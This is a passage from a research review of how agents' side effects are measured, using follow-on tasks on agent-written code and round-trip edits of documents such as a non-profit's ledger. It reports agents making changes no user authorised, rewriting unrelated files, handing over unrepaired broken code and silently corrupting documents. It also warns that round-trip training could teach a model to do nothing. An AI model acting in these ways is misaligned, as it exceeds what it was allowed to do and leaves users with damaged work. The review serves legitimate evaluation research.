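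### Do the two literatures refer to each other?

The papers by Li, Pan and Patel and their colleagues all save what an agent leaves behind and start further work from it, but none of them cites attainable utility preservation or the future-task approach. Pan and colleagues instead trace their question to technical debt, programmers' long-standing term for the future cost of a change that meets an immediate need. This idea is very close to Krakovna's account of why side effects matter.

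Dokme and colleagues cite relative reachability and describe their search for repairs as a way to extend its concern with reachable states to agents that use tools. They make this connection by labeling mistakes as repairable or unrepairable, but they don't calculate a reachability score. They also don't compare the models' results with a reference state, since every continuation starts after the mistake.

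Other researchers measure side effects without follow-on tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program flags every other change. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change, such as replying to a customer and then commenting on an internal ticket as well. This method catches a change whether or not it causes anyone a problem later, but somebody must write the list for each task. The paper leaves coding agents to future work, because a list for them would have to specify files and the meaning of edits. It doesn't cite the reinforcement-learning work either.

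In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs from two benchmarks for office and app tasks, added a change that nobody had requested, and found that the automatic checkers often still passed the runs. The paper relates this gap in the checkers to the frame problem and to earlier safety research on side effects by Amodei and colleagues, but not to measures of preserved options.

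From the other direction, Overman and Bayati, who adapted the penalty of attainable utility preservation, cite the future-task paper but never start a later task. One part of their method could make use of follow-on results. Instead of fixing the weight λ on the penalty, they adjust it after each decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target rate)

where η is a step size and the loss, between 0 and 1, records whether something undesirable happened. The agent becomes more cautious after a loss and less cautious otherwise, and they prove that the long-run average loss settles at or below the target. A designer could set the loss to 1 whenever a follow-on task fails from the agent's state and succeeds from the reference state.

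The proof requires that a sufficiently cautious agent, which in the end does nothing, stops causing losses. Follow-on tasks can easily violate this condition. If the reference is a competent person's completion and the follow-on task depends on the first one, an agent that does nothing leaves its successor without the code it needs. The loss is then 1, so λ rises and the agent becomes even less likely to do the work.

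## What have follow-on tasks shown about software written by agents?

By late 2026, researchers had run this kind of comparison on thousands of pairs of programming tasks. Agents usually did worse when they started from an agent's code than when they started from a developer's code. This may be because the agent's code works but is awkward to extend, or because it is already broken and the next agent doesn't repair it. Better tests can catch broken code, but not code that is only awkward to extend. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to support different explanations.

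### Restoring deleted functions

Patel and colleagues studied working code by applying their method, CodeThread, to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Each model restored functions that had been deleted, then tried to solve the original issue twice, once with its own versions of the functions in place and once with the developers' versions.

Patel and colleagues kept a restored version only if it passed every test of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the issue, so that the follow-on task remained to be done. This left between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model. The models failed on different tasks, so the comparison uses the 406 tasks that all four had in common. Each cell below gives the percentage of issues solved from the developers' code, then from the model's own code.

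| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |
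| **All (406)** | **53.2 → 47.0** | **46.1 → 46.1** | **52.2 → 42.6** | **53.4 → 47.3** |

Success rates were lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The two small benchmarks add little evidence because Claude's gain on FeatBench and the differences on SWE-bench Multilingual each come from a single task.

Over all 406 tasks, the four models together lost about 5.5 points. Three of them lost between 6 and 10, but GPT-5 solved 187 issues whether it started from its own code or the developers'. It may write code that is easier to build on, or it may cope better with awkward code. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each model worked only on its own code and the developers'.

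The loss also varied with the kind of follow-on task, averaging 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

### What the agents had changed

Across all tasks, including those the models didn't share, a model succeeded starting from one version of the code and failed starting from the other in 454 pairs. In 64.3 per cent of these, it succeeded from the developers' code. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance if both kinds of code were equally good.

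Patel and colleagues first tried to predict which version wins using measures that programmers use to judge code without running it, such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. None of these measures predicted the winner when computed on the restored functions.

A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. If it had, the odds that the developers' version was the one that led to success were 1.83 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the odds were 1.5 to 1 without such a change, a 60 per cent chance, they would be about 2.7 to 1 with one, or 73 per cent. A language model identified the functions changed in this way. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48, and a second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

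These changes explain only part of the gap. In 262 of the pairs where the developers' version did better, the agent's functions differed from the originals in behaviour, scope or completeness. The difference usually remained after the second edit, but a language-model judge could trace the failing test to it in only 54 of the 262 pairs.

In one of those 54 cases, the agent added a property that disabled a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine follow-on tests failed. In another, the original function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepted it and built a result. Both restored versions had passed every existing test because no test covered these behaviors. The code was already wrong when the agent handed it over, so these failures are weak evidence about whether agents write code that is hard to extend.

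### Three tasks in a row

Pan and colleagues measured how much of the loss comes from code that is already broken. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is a sequence of three changes that the projects' developers made. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file. Before using an episode, the researchers replayed the developers' patches and checked that each one left the tests of earlier tasks passing, except where a later patch changed the behaviour on purpose. So if an agent's code fails an earlier test, the agent is responsible.

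One study tested five coding systems, including OpenHands and Claude Code, with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own earlier changes, which gave 1,996 pairs.

The systems solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own history (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model and grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. It was 14.0 points when the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass.

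Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by the state of the code left by the agent's own earlier work. The table gives the share of tasks after which all old and new tests passed, and the difference in success on the new task alone.

| Code the agent inherited from itself | Pairs | All tests pass, developers' history | All tests pass, agent's history | New task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
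| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

In 68 per cent of cases, the inherited code already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never repaired it. These old failures lower the stricter score even if the agent does the new task perfectly. But the agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often.

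In one pair of tasks, for example, the project reads files that list changes to code, and the agent first had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The agent's function dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the main class accept strings too. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty splitting and failed again.

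The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. On the 619 pairs in the last row, the agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own history (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents consists mainly of failures that nobody repaired, and they advise running the tests of earlier tasks after every change.

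### Gains as well as losses

An agent's earlier work sometimes helps. Of those 619 pairs, 53 succeeded only from the agent's own history and 36 only from the developers'. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, 162 of the 454 split pairs favoured the agent's code.

Pan and colleagues found that when an agent's earlier edit had touched more of the functions needed for the next task, the odds of a gain were about 2.2 times as high for each standard deviation of overlap, and the agent used 14 per cent fewer tokens. They excluded tasks that the earlier edit had already solved. They call this analysis exploratory because it rests on 53 gains and uses the developers' next patch, which would not be available in advance.

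The follow-on score subtracts losses from gains, so it can be near zero even when many tasks became easier and many became harder. Attainable utility preservation counts both as impact. Under that rule, the result here would be 89 changed outcomes out of 619, or 14 per cent, instead of a net gain of 2.7 points. But many of the 89 changes may be due to chance, so counting gains and losses separately would require running every task several times from each state.

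### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

In both experiments, some agents built on agent-written code that had passed its tests. They did about 5.5 points worse than on developers' code in one experiment and no worse in the other.

The results disagree less than they seem to. The gain of 2.7 points is in tasks solved with all earlier tests still passing. On the new task alone, Pan and colleagues found a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. Their data are therefore consistent with a modest loss, close to the 4.1 points that Patel and colleagues found for bug fixes.

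The first tasks also differ. Patel and colleagues asked agents to rewrite functions that the tests only partly covered, and the follow-on issue concerned those same functions, so any unnoticed difference from the original was likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, the agent made a small new change, and the next task often involved other code. Only 122 of the 200 later tasks involved a file that an earlier developer patch had changed. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since Pan and colleagues found that overlap with the next task tended to help.

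The filters work in opposite directions. Patel and colleagues discarded restored functions that already solved the follow-on issue, although a user would count those as a benefit of the agent's work. Including them would have narrowed the gap, but they don't report by how much. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that were already solved, but these were only 1.5 per cent of the pairs with clean inherited code. The clean group includes only episodes in which the agent had done its earlier tasks correctly. Those episodes were probably easier, since the systems passed all tests in 54.3 per cent of them even when starting from the developers' history, compared with 23.7 per cent of the rest. Awkward code may do less harm when the next task is easy, so this restriction may have narrowed the gap.

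The experiments also used different models. GPT-5 showed no loss in one of them, so a study with other models could easily find a larger or smaller gap. Both experiments ran each task once from each state, and only Pan and colleagues had a way to estimate the resulting noise.

Finally, code that passes its tests can still contain faults. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, the agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The library's developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the places that the task used. The agent's code passed the tests for that task and the next, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task because code that the developers had added in the meantime relied on the shared names. Pan and colleagues would count the code that the agent started the third task with as clean.

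An experiment could show why follow-on agents do worse with the first agent's code by giving them three versions: the developers', the first agent's, and a repaired copy of the first agent's. Researchers would make the repaired copy by running the developers' and the first agent's code on many inputs and correcting every unintended difference in behaviour, without reorganising the code. If follow-on agents did as well with the repaired copy as with the developers' code, hidden faults would explain the gap. If they still did worse, the first agent's code would be harder to build on. Tasks in which the first agent rewrites deleted functions suit this test, because the original functions show what the code should do.

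Several models should attempt each follow-on task several times from each version, and the developers' version should be included twice to measure noise. The experiment would also have to be large. If the two results differ in 14 per cent of pairs, as in Pan and colleagues' clean group, detecting a loss of 3 percentage points with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,250 independent pairs, twice as many as that group contained.

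### Chains of related bugs

A third paired experiment found a much larger loss. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 bugs from 54 Python projects and grouped them into 100 chains, in which the developers' fixes change some of the same files, functions or classes. An agent fixed each chain's bugs in order, working in a fresh session each time on the code left by its earlier fixes. In a reference condition, the agent started each bug from code with the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. This condition separates the effect of inherited code from task difficulty, although Pan and colleagues list ChainSWE among the benchmarks that can't.

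Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, the success rate was 58.9 per cent when agents worked from the developers' code and 36.5 per cent when they worked from their own. On the first bug, where both conditions started from the same code, the rates were nearly equal, at 55.4 and 55.8 per cent. On the second bug, agents succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time from the developers' code and 34.9 per cent from their own, and on the third, 64.9 and 21.9 per cent. Letting the agent keep its conversation from earlier bugs barely changed the average.

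Part of this gap comes from how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept a chain only if another model, working from the developers' code, solved more than half of its bugs. The bugs in a chain also overlap by design, so an early mistake is likely to matter later.

Jin and colleagues found that 318 of 663 later failures, or 48 per cent, were on bugs that the same model had solved when it started from the developers' code. Where they could trace such failures to one shared file, earlier edits that did too little were the cause about nine times as often as edits that did too much. In one chain, the developers' first fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed because it needed the other changes. In another chain, the agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing a bug. The next issue concerned two of those files, and all eight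 of its tests failed.

Only the rewritten files are a side effect in the strict sense. The missing edits are either unfinished work or extra work that the developers did but nobody asked the agent to do. When an evaluator uses a person's patch as the reference, the follow-on score counts all of these together.

The same is true of SWE-Maintain, where the systems solved only about 43 per cent of the first tasks. In 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no usable change. Much of the loss that follow-on tasks have revealed so far therefore comes from work the agents didn't complete. To look for side effects in the strict sense, an evaluator could use later tasks that don't depend on earlier ones, such as the 55 in SWE-Maintain, or first check that the agent has completed its task, as Patel and colleagues did.

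### Sequences without a second starting point

Other benchmarks also make agents build on their own code, but start each later task from only one state. They show whether an agent can keep developing a project, but not how much of a later failure is due to the code from earlier tasks.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts from an empty folder, and each checkpoint adds requirements. In one problem, it builds a tool for searching source code, first for Python, then for two more languages, then for another three. If it writes the Python rules into every function, it will have to rewrite much of the tool later. The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

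None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints, or 28.1 per cent excluding tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. The difference roughly measures how often the new work was correct but old failures remained. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent and the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. The later checkpoints may also be harder, and without a second starting point for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the decline that explains.

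The bias can also make the loss look smaller than it is. In ChainSWE, the third bug was easier than the first when agents started from the developers' code. The runs on the agents' own code, taken alone, show a fall of about 34 points from the first bug to the third, while the paired comparison shows a loss of 43.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave agents a different kind of sequence. Each of 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and aims at a version that is 233 days newer on average. One agent reads the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another changes the code, for up to 20 rounds. After each round, the code gets a score:

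- if it passes at least as many tests as at the start: (tests gained) / (tests that the newer version gained)
- if it passes fewer: −(tests lost) / (tests passed at the start)

If the old version passes 100 tests and the newer one 150, code that passes 130 scores 0.6 and code that passes 90 scores −0.1. The final score is a weighted average over rounds, in which round i has weight γ^i. Unlike a discount factor, γ is at least 1, so later rounds count more. With γ = 1.1, the twentieth round counts about six times as much as the first. The weights rise because untidy early work is expected to slow an agent down later.

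Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most of them broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. These broken tests are direct evidence of damage. The overall score is harder to interpret because the requirements left for later rounds tend to be the difficult ones. A later release of the benchmark contains 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

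*SWE-Chain* (2026) tested nine combinations of models and tools on 12 chains of package upgrades. On average, they solved 44.8 per cent of the upgrades. This figure does not separate failures caused by the difficulty of an upgrade from those caused by faulty code inherited from earlier upgrades.

### Could a measure of the code itself replace the later task?

Running follow-on tasks is expensive, so it would be useful to predict their results from the code. Orlanski and colleagues measured two properties of code, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten separate paths, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human projects.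 The comparison is loose because the human projects do different jobs and many are far larger.

It is less clear whether these properties harm later work. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The tidier code didn't make the agent more successful on later checkpoints, and the share of checkpoints at which all tests passed fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

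In the paired experiments, too, no standard measure of the restored functions predicted Patel and colleagues' results. None of the six properties of earlier changes that Pan and colleagues tested, including size and complexity, predicted when a change would harm the next task. Simpler code was, however, associated with more gains.

Different measures can also rank the same code differently. Chen and colleagues compared agent code with the developers' code on problems that the agents had solved. On a tool that checks formatting and naming conventions, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers, but on an index of maintainability all 20 scored worse. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, also found that such measures contradict each other. They got more consistent results by changing a program's requirements and measuring the effort needed to adapt the code.

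### When people extend the code

All of these experiments use a language model as the follow-on agent, but *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used people. In the first phase of the trial, developers added a feature to a Java web application for recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Across both phases, 95 per cent of the 151 participants were professional developers.

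Participants who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95 per cent interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower and a p-value of 0.56. Test coverage was the same in both groups, and a commercial score of code quality differed by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 10. The static measures again showed a possible problem, but it wasn't reflected in completion times. People working on AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the others.

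Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 128 people in the second phase, but they had 75. With that number, a difference had to be fairly large, about two thirds of a standard deviation, for them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. About half of the participants took breaks, so many of the finishing times are their own estimates. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If awkward code made some of them give up, comparing finishing times would not show it.

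The trial also predates the agents in the other experiments. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer therefore guided every AI-assisted solution, and only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase. The trial provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote alone, or about the broken code that caused most of the loss in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

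Borg and colleagues also describe a more recent study by He and others (2026), who followed 806 GitHub projects. They found that projects that adopted Cursor developed faster at first, but also accumulated more complex code and more warnings from automatic checkers. They concluded that the early gains tend to give way to a maintenance burden. The study measured whole projects over time, so it could not compare how the same later task went when started from two versions of the code.

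## What have follow-on tasks shown about documents edited by agents?

Programmers can check a change to code by running tests, but most documents have no tests. An edit such as reorganising a set of accounts can have several good results, so there is no single right answer to compare it with. In a round trip, the same model makes an edit and then undoes it, so the evaluator only has to compare the final document with the original.

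In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark from such round trips and used it to test 19 language models. The benchmark covers 52 professional fields, including crystallography, music notation and accounting.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

The benchmark has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

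One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is first instructed to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, without the original ledger or the earlier conversation, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one file in chronological order. If the model has not lost or changed anything, the result is the original ledger. Other tasks for this ledger include converting the amounts to euros and back.

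Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips of two edits each, starting each trip from the document the previous one had produced. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the researchers repeated some in shuffled order. After every round trip, they scored the document against the original.

### How similar are two recipes?

The score runs from 0 to 1, and its calculation differs by field. A program first converts each document into a structured form. For a recipe, this is a list of ingredients with quantities, a list of steps and a list of tips. A second program compares the two versions, weighting the ingredients and steps at 40 per cent each and the tips at 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g or reordering the ingredients doesn't.

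To calibrate each program, Laban and colleagues deleted parts of a document and checked that the score fell at least in proportion. If they removed two of ten sections, for example, the score could be at most 0.8. This test shows that the programs detect missing content, but it can't show that they detect every altered detail. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may go unnoticed.

Writing 52 such programs took a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general-purpose measure would have been good enough. They compared the scores of 9,851 documents with those from several alternatives, such as counting changed characters or asking GPT-5.4 to rate the similarity from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.634 with the field-specific scores (1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order). But many of the documents were obviously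 too short or too long. Among those within about 20 per cent of the right length, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring that gives 0.22, which is why they report that general measures explain at most 25 per cent of the variation in their scores for these documents. The corresponding figure for the whole sample is 40 per cent.

The model tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, and counting characters penalised harmless changes. However, the comparison treats the field-specific score as correct, so any mistake in the programs that compute it counts against the alternatives.

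### Twenty edits later

The table shows six of the 19 models. A large drop is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
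| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Laban and colleagues found that the three best models lost or corrupted an average of 25 per cent of document content, and that the average across all 19 models was 50 per cent. Missing items account for about 70 per cent of the loss with the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 per cent with the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the Claude models' loss comes from items that are still there but wrong, which readers are less likely to notice than missing ones.

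Most of the loss comes from a few bad round trips. Large drops account for at least 80 per cent of it in every model, and 62 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no large drops. Someone who gave that model twenty edits would therefore often get back a nearly intact document, and sometimes a badly damaged one.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only field in which most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 fields, more than any other model. Documents with a repetitive structure were generally damaged slightly less than ordinary prose.

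Longer documents were damaged more. In a separate test on five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Varied tasks also did more damage than repeated ones. GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1 when it repeated one round trip ten times and at 66.9 when it rotated through different tasks on the same documents. The main experiment repeats some tasks, so ten different ones would probably have done more damage.

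Laban and colleagues conclude that a score after two edits is "not always predictive" of the score after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after twenty. These two are an exception, since the 19 models rank in nearly the same order after two edits as after twenty, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A short test is good enough to choose between most models, but not to estimate how much damage a long job will do. For example, if GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3 per cent of the document in every round trip, it would have ended at 56, but it ended at 71.5.

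The newest models in the experiment are from March 2026. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so these figures are likely to become outdated quickly.

### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code, since an agent that changes only the relevant lines should have fewer chances to corrupt the rest. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. The loss was about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 9 for GPT-4.1.

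The tools seem to have filled the models' input with extra text, giving them two to five times as many tokens. The models also mostly kept rewriting whole files. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 per cent of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10 per cent, which may explain why the newer model lost less. The agents had no tool for replacing a single passage, so they could make a small edit only by writing a program.

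After the paper attracted attention, its authors published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. They also warn that the test's basic tools don't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software, but they give no scores for such systems.

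Evidence from related benchmarks suggests that the choice of tools matters a great deal. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested one model, GLM-5, with four sets of agent software on 50 spreadsheet tasks. Scores for making the requested modifications were within 4 points of each other, but accuracy varied widely and was only 8.66 per cent with two general coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code.

The tools agents use can also damage documents. A Word file is a compressed folder of XML files, which mark up text with tags. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked this folder, edited the XML and packed it up again. An edit that looked correct could still break references elsewhere in the file, and Word might then refuse to open it or silently drop the changes. DELEGATE-52 can't detect this kind of damage because it uses only plain-text formats.

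*PatchWrite* (2026) proposes a more cautious procedure for scientific manuscripts. The agent may change only a short stretch of text. The software then checks that the manuscript still compiles and that its citations are in order. If either check fails, it restores the last good version. So far, the procedure has been tested with only one model and 24 short manuscripts. It would stop an agent from dropping half a ledger while changing one line, but it would be less useful for splitting the ledger, because a split affects every entry.

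### Why a round trip is a reversibility test

A round trip is a reversibility test with a single follow-on task, which is to return to the starting state. Unlike the gridworld agents, a model in DELEGATE-52 gets no reward for doing its original task, so it would get a perfect score if it returned the ledger unchanged both times.

Laban and colleagues sampled 12,409 edits across all levels of score and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the model had attempted the instruction, successfully or not. In 93.8 per cent of cases the model had attempted all or part of it. In 3 per cent it had returned the document unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced something unrelated. The low scores therefore come mostly from failed attempts.

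The same check found a milder form of the problem in 16.7 per cent of the sampled edits, where the model carried out only part of the instruction. A half-finished edit is usually easier to undo, so the published scores may be somewhat too high. The problem would be worse if a developer used round trips to train a model, because the model could learn to do nothing. Laban and colleagues warn against this and suggest also rewarding the model for following the instruction.

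An evaluator can't tell from a low score which of the two edits went wrong. Suppose the merged ledger is missing three payments. The model may have dropped them while splitting the ledger, which would be a side effect of the first edit, or overlooked them while merging the files. Merging entries by date is mechanical, so a short program can do it instead, and any payment still missing must have been lost in the split. Where no program can undo the edit, the evaluator can have several models try to undo it from the same edited files and look for the errors they all share.

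Some errors disappear when the second edit reverses the first. Suppose the model splits expenses into files by category and puts a taxi fare in the meals file, but copies the entry itself correctly. When the next session merges all the files by date, the fare returns to its old place and the score is 1. Anyone who used the split files before the merge would have had the wrong total for travel. Laban and colleagues assume that the second edit rarely corrects an error in the first. They inspected low scores and found that these reflected real damage, but this check can't reveal errors like the misplaced fare, which don't lower the score.

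The method also works only for edits that have an inverse, so Laban and colleagues left out deletion, summarising and changes of style. They kept some tasks that would otherwise lose information by telling the model to record it separately. For instance, a model that rearranges the sections of a document also writes their original order into a second file. This makes the task reversible, but few users would ask for the second file.

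For some excluded edits, a successful undo would be a sign that the edit had failed. A lawyer who tells an agent to remove a client's name from a contract doesn't want anyone to be able to restore it. A round trip would give a thorough redaction a poor score, but could give a perfect score to one that left the name hidden in the file. The broken egg in the kitchen raised the same difficulty.

The experiment provides some direct evidence about tasks other than undoing an edit, because each round trip after the first starts from a document that earlier ones may have damaged. Among the sampled edits with the lowest scores, below 20, the judge classified 8 per cent of the instructions as no longer feasible because earlier edits had removed the parts of the document they referred to. But Laban and colleagues didn't run the same instructions on both damaged and intact copies, so they can't say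 how much harder milder damage made later work.

### Checking the file at handover

Other benchmarks check office files for damage without using a follow-on task. *DocOps* (2026) contains 210 tasks on documents in their original formats, and checks whether the agent made the requested change and preserved the rest of the document. Agents did substantially worse on longer tasks whose steps depended on one another. *WordEval* (2026) inspects the state of a document inside Word after an agent edits it. Even the strongest of the eight agent systems it tested did worse when it had to combine several edits in one document.

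*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) includes 50 office tasks and inspects the whole folder the agent leaves behind. This catches an agent that writes a plausible summary but never updates the workbook it summarises. All three closely resemble the pass-to-pass tests for code.

Changing one fact in a document can make other statements wrong, and this damage is especially easy to miss at handover. If the number of participants in a study is changed from 200 to 40, for example, a later sentence that calls the sample large is now wrong. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models update such sentences after a factual change in a scientific manuscript. On the harder cases, where the dependent sentence doesn't simply repeat the fact, scores ranged from 0.148 to 0.705, and the best system missed roughly 30 per cent of the necessary changes. A missed sentence is unfinished work and not a side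 effect in the strict sense, but it leaves a contradiction for the next reader.

### Successive tasks in office work

Few researchers have run chains of tasks on office files, and fewer still have compared different starting points. The clearest paired comparison comes from web development. *MT-Web2Code* (2026) tested 13 coding agents on building and revising web pages over several turns, with each turn starting either from the agent's own previous page or from a correct version of that page. The tasks were about equally hard at every turn. Quality stayed similar across turns when the agents started from a correct page, but it fell substantially when they built on their own work. This agrees with the experiments on software, but some of the inherited faults here concern how a page looks, which few software tests check.

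Accounting is well suited to testing follow-on tasks, because each month starts from the balances of the last. Penrose Labs, a New York research company, had language models close the books of a real software company for each month of a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month, but became less accurate later. The test used only one starting point for each month, so it can't show how much of the later error came from earlier months.

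Researchers can also estimate the inherited share by tracing which answers depend on which. *AvalancheBench* (2026) did this for linked questions about data, where some questions reuse earlier results. Across four agent configurations, the lost points were divided as follows.

| Kind of failure | Share of points lost |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer that neither caused nor inherited another failure | 57.8% |
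| Wrong answer that made at least one later answer wrong | 13.3% |
| Wrong answer inherited from an earlier question | 28.5% |

Each wrong answer that spread made about two later answers wrong. Grading only the first answer would have missed more than two thirds of the points lost to such an error. This method needs no second run, but someone must know in advance which questions legitimately depend on which. These dependencies are easy to identify when a designer has written the questions, and harder to identify in a folder of ordinary files.

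In *CORPGEN* (2026), simulated employees work on dozens of tasks at once in a single environment that lasts for hours, each task taking 10 to 30 steps or more. This setup is closer to an ordinary office than any other described here. But the agents also have to keep track of all their tasks, so a failure may come from what an agent forgot as easily as from what it left in the files.

### What would a fuller test of documents look like?

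A fuller test would replace the single request to undo the edit with the kinds of request people later make of a document, such as answering questions about it, adding to it or checking it for mistakes. As with code, each request would start once from the agent's file and once from a reference file.

Suppose an agent has tidied a ledger that Hack Club keeps as a spreadsheet. The table lists three kinds of damage the agent might have done, and the result of each later request if the follow-on agent trusts the file.

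| Damage | Question: how much went on travel? | Update: add ten payments and report the balance | Audit: which payments have no receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi fare now counts as a meal | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A fixed number has replaced the formula for the balance | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The notes with receipt numbers have gone | Right | Right | Wrong |

Each kind of damage affects a different request, so an evaluator who asked only questions would miss two of the three. The fixed number, like a hard-coded value in a program, remains correct until somebody adds a payment, so comparing the displayed values would not reveal it either.

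The unedited ledger can serve as the reference for a question about travel, but the reference for a request to send each department its file has to be a ledger that a competent bookkeeper has split.

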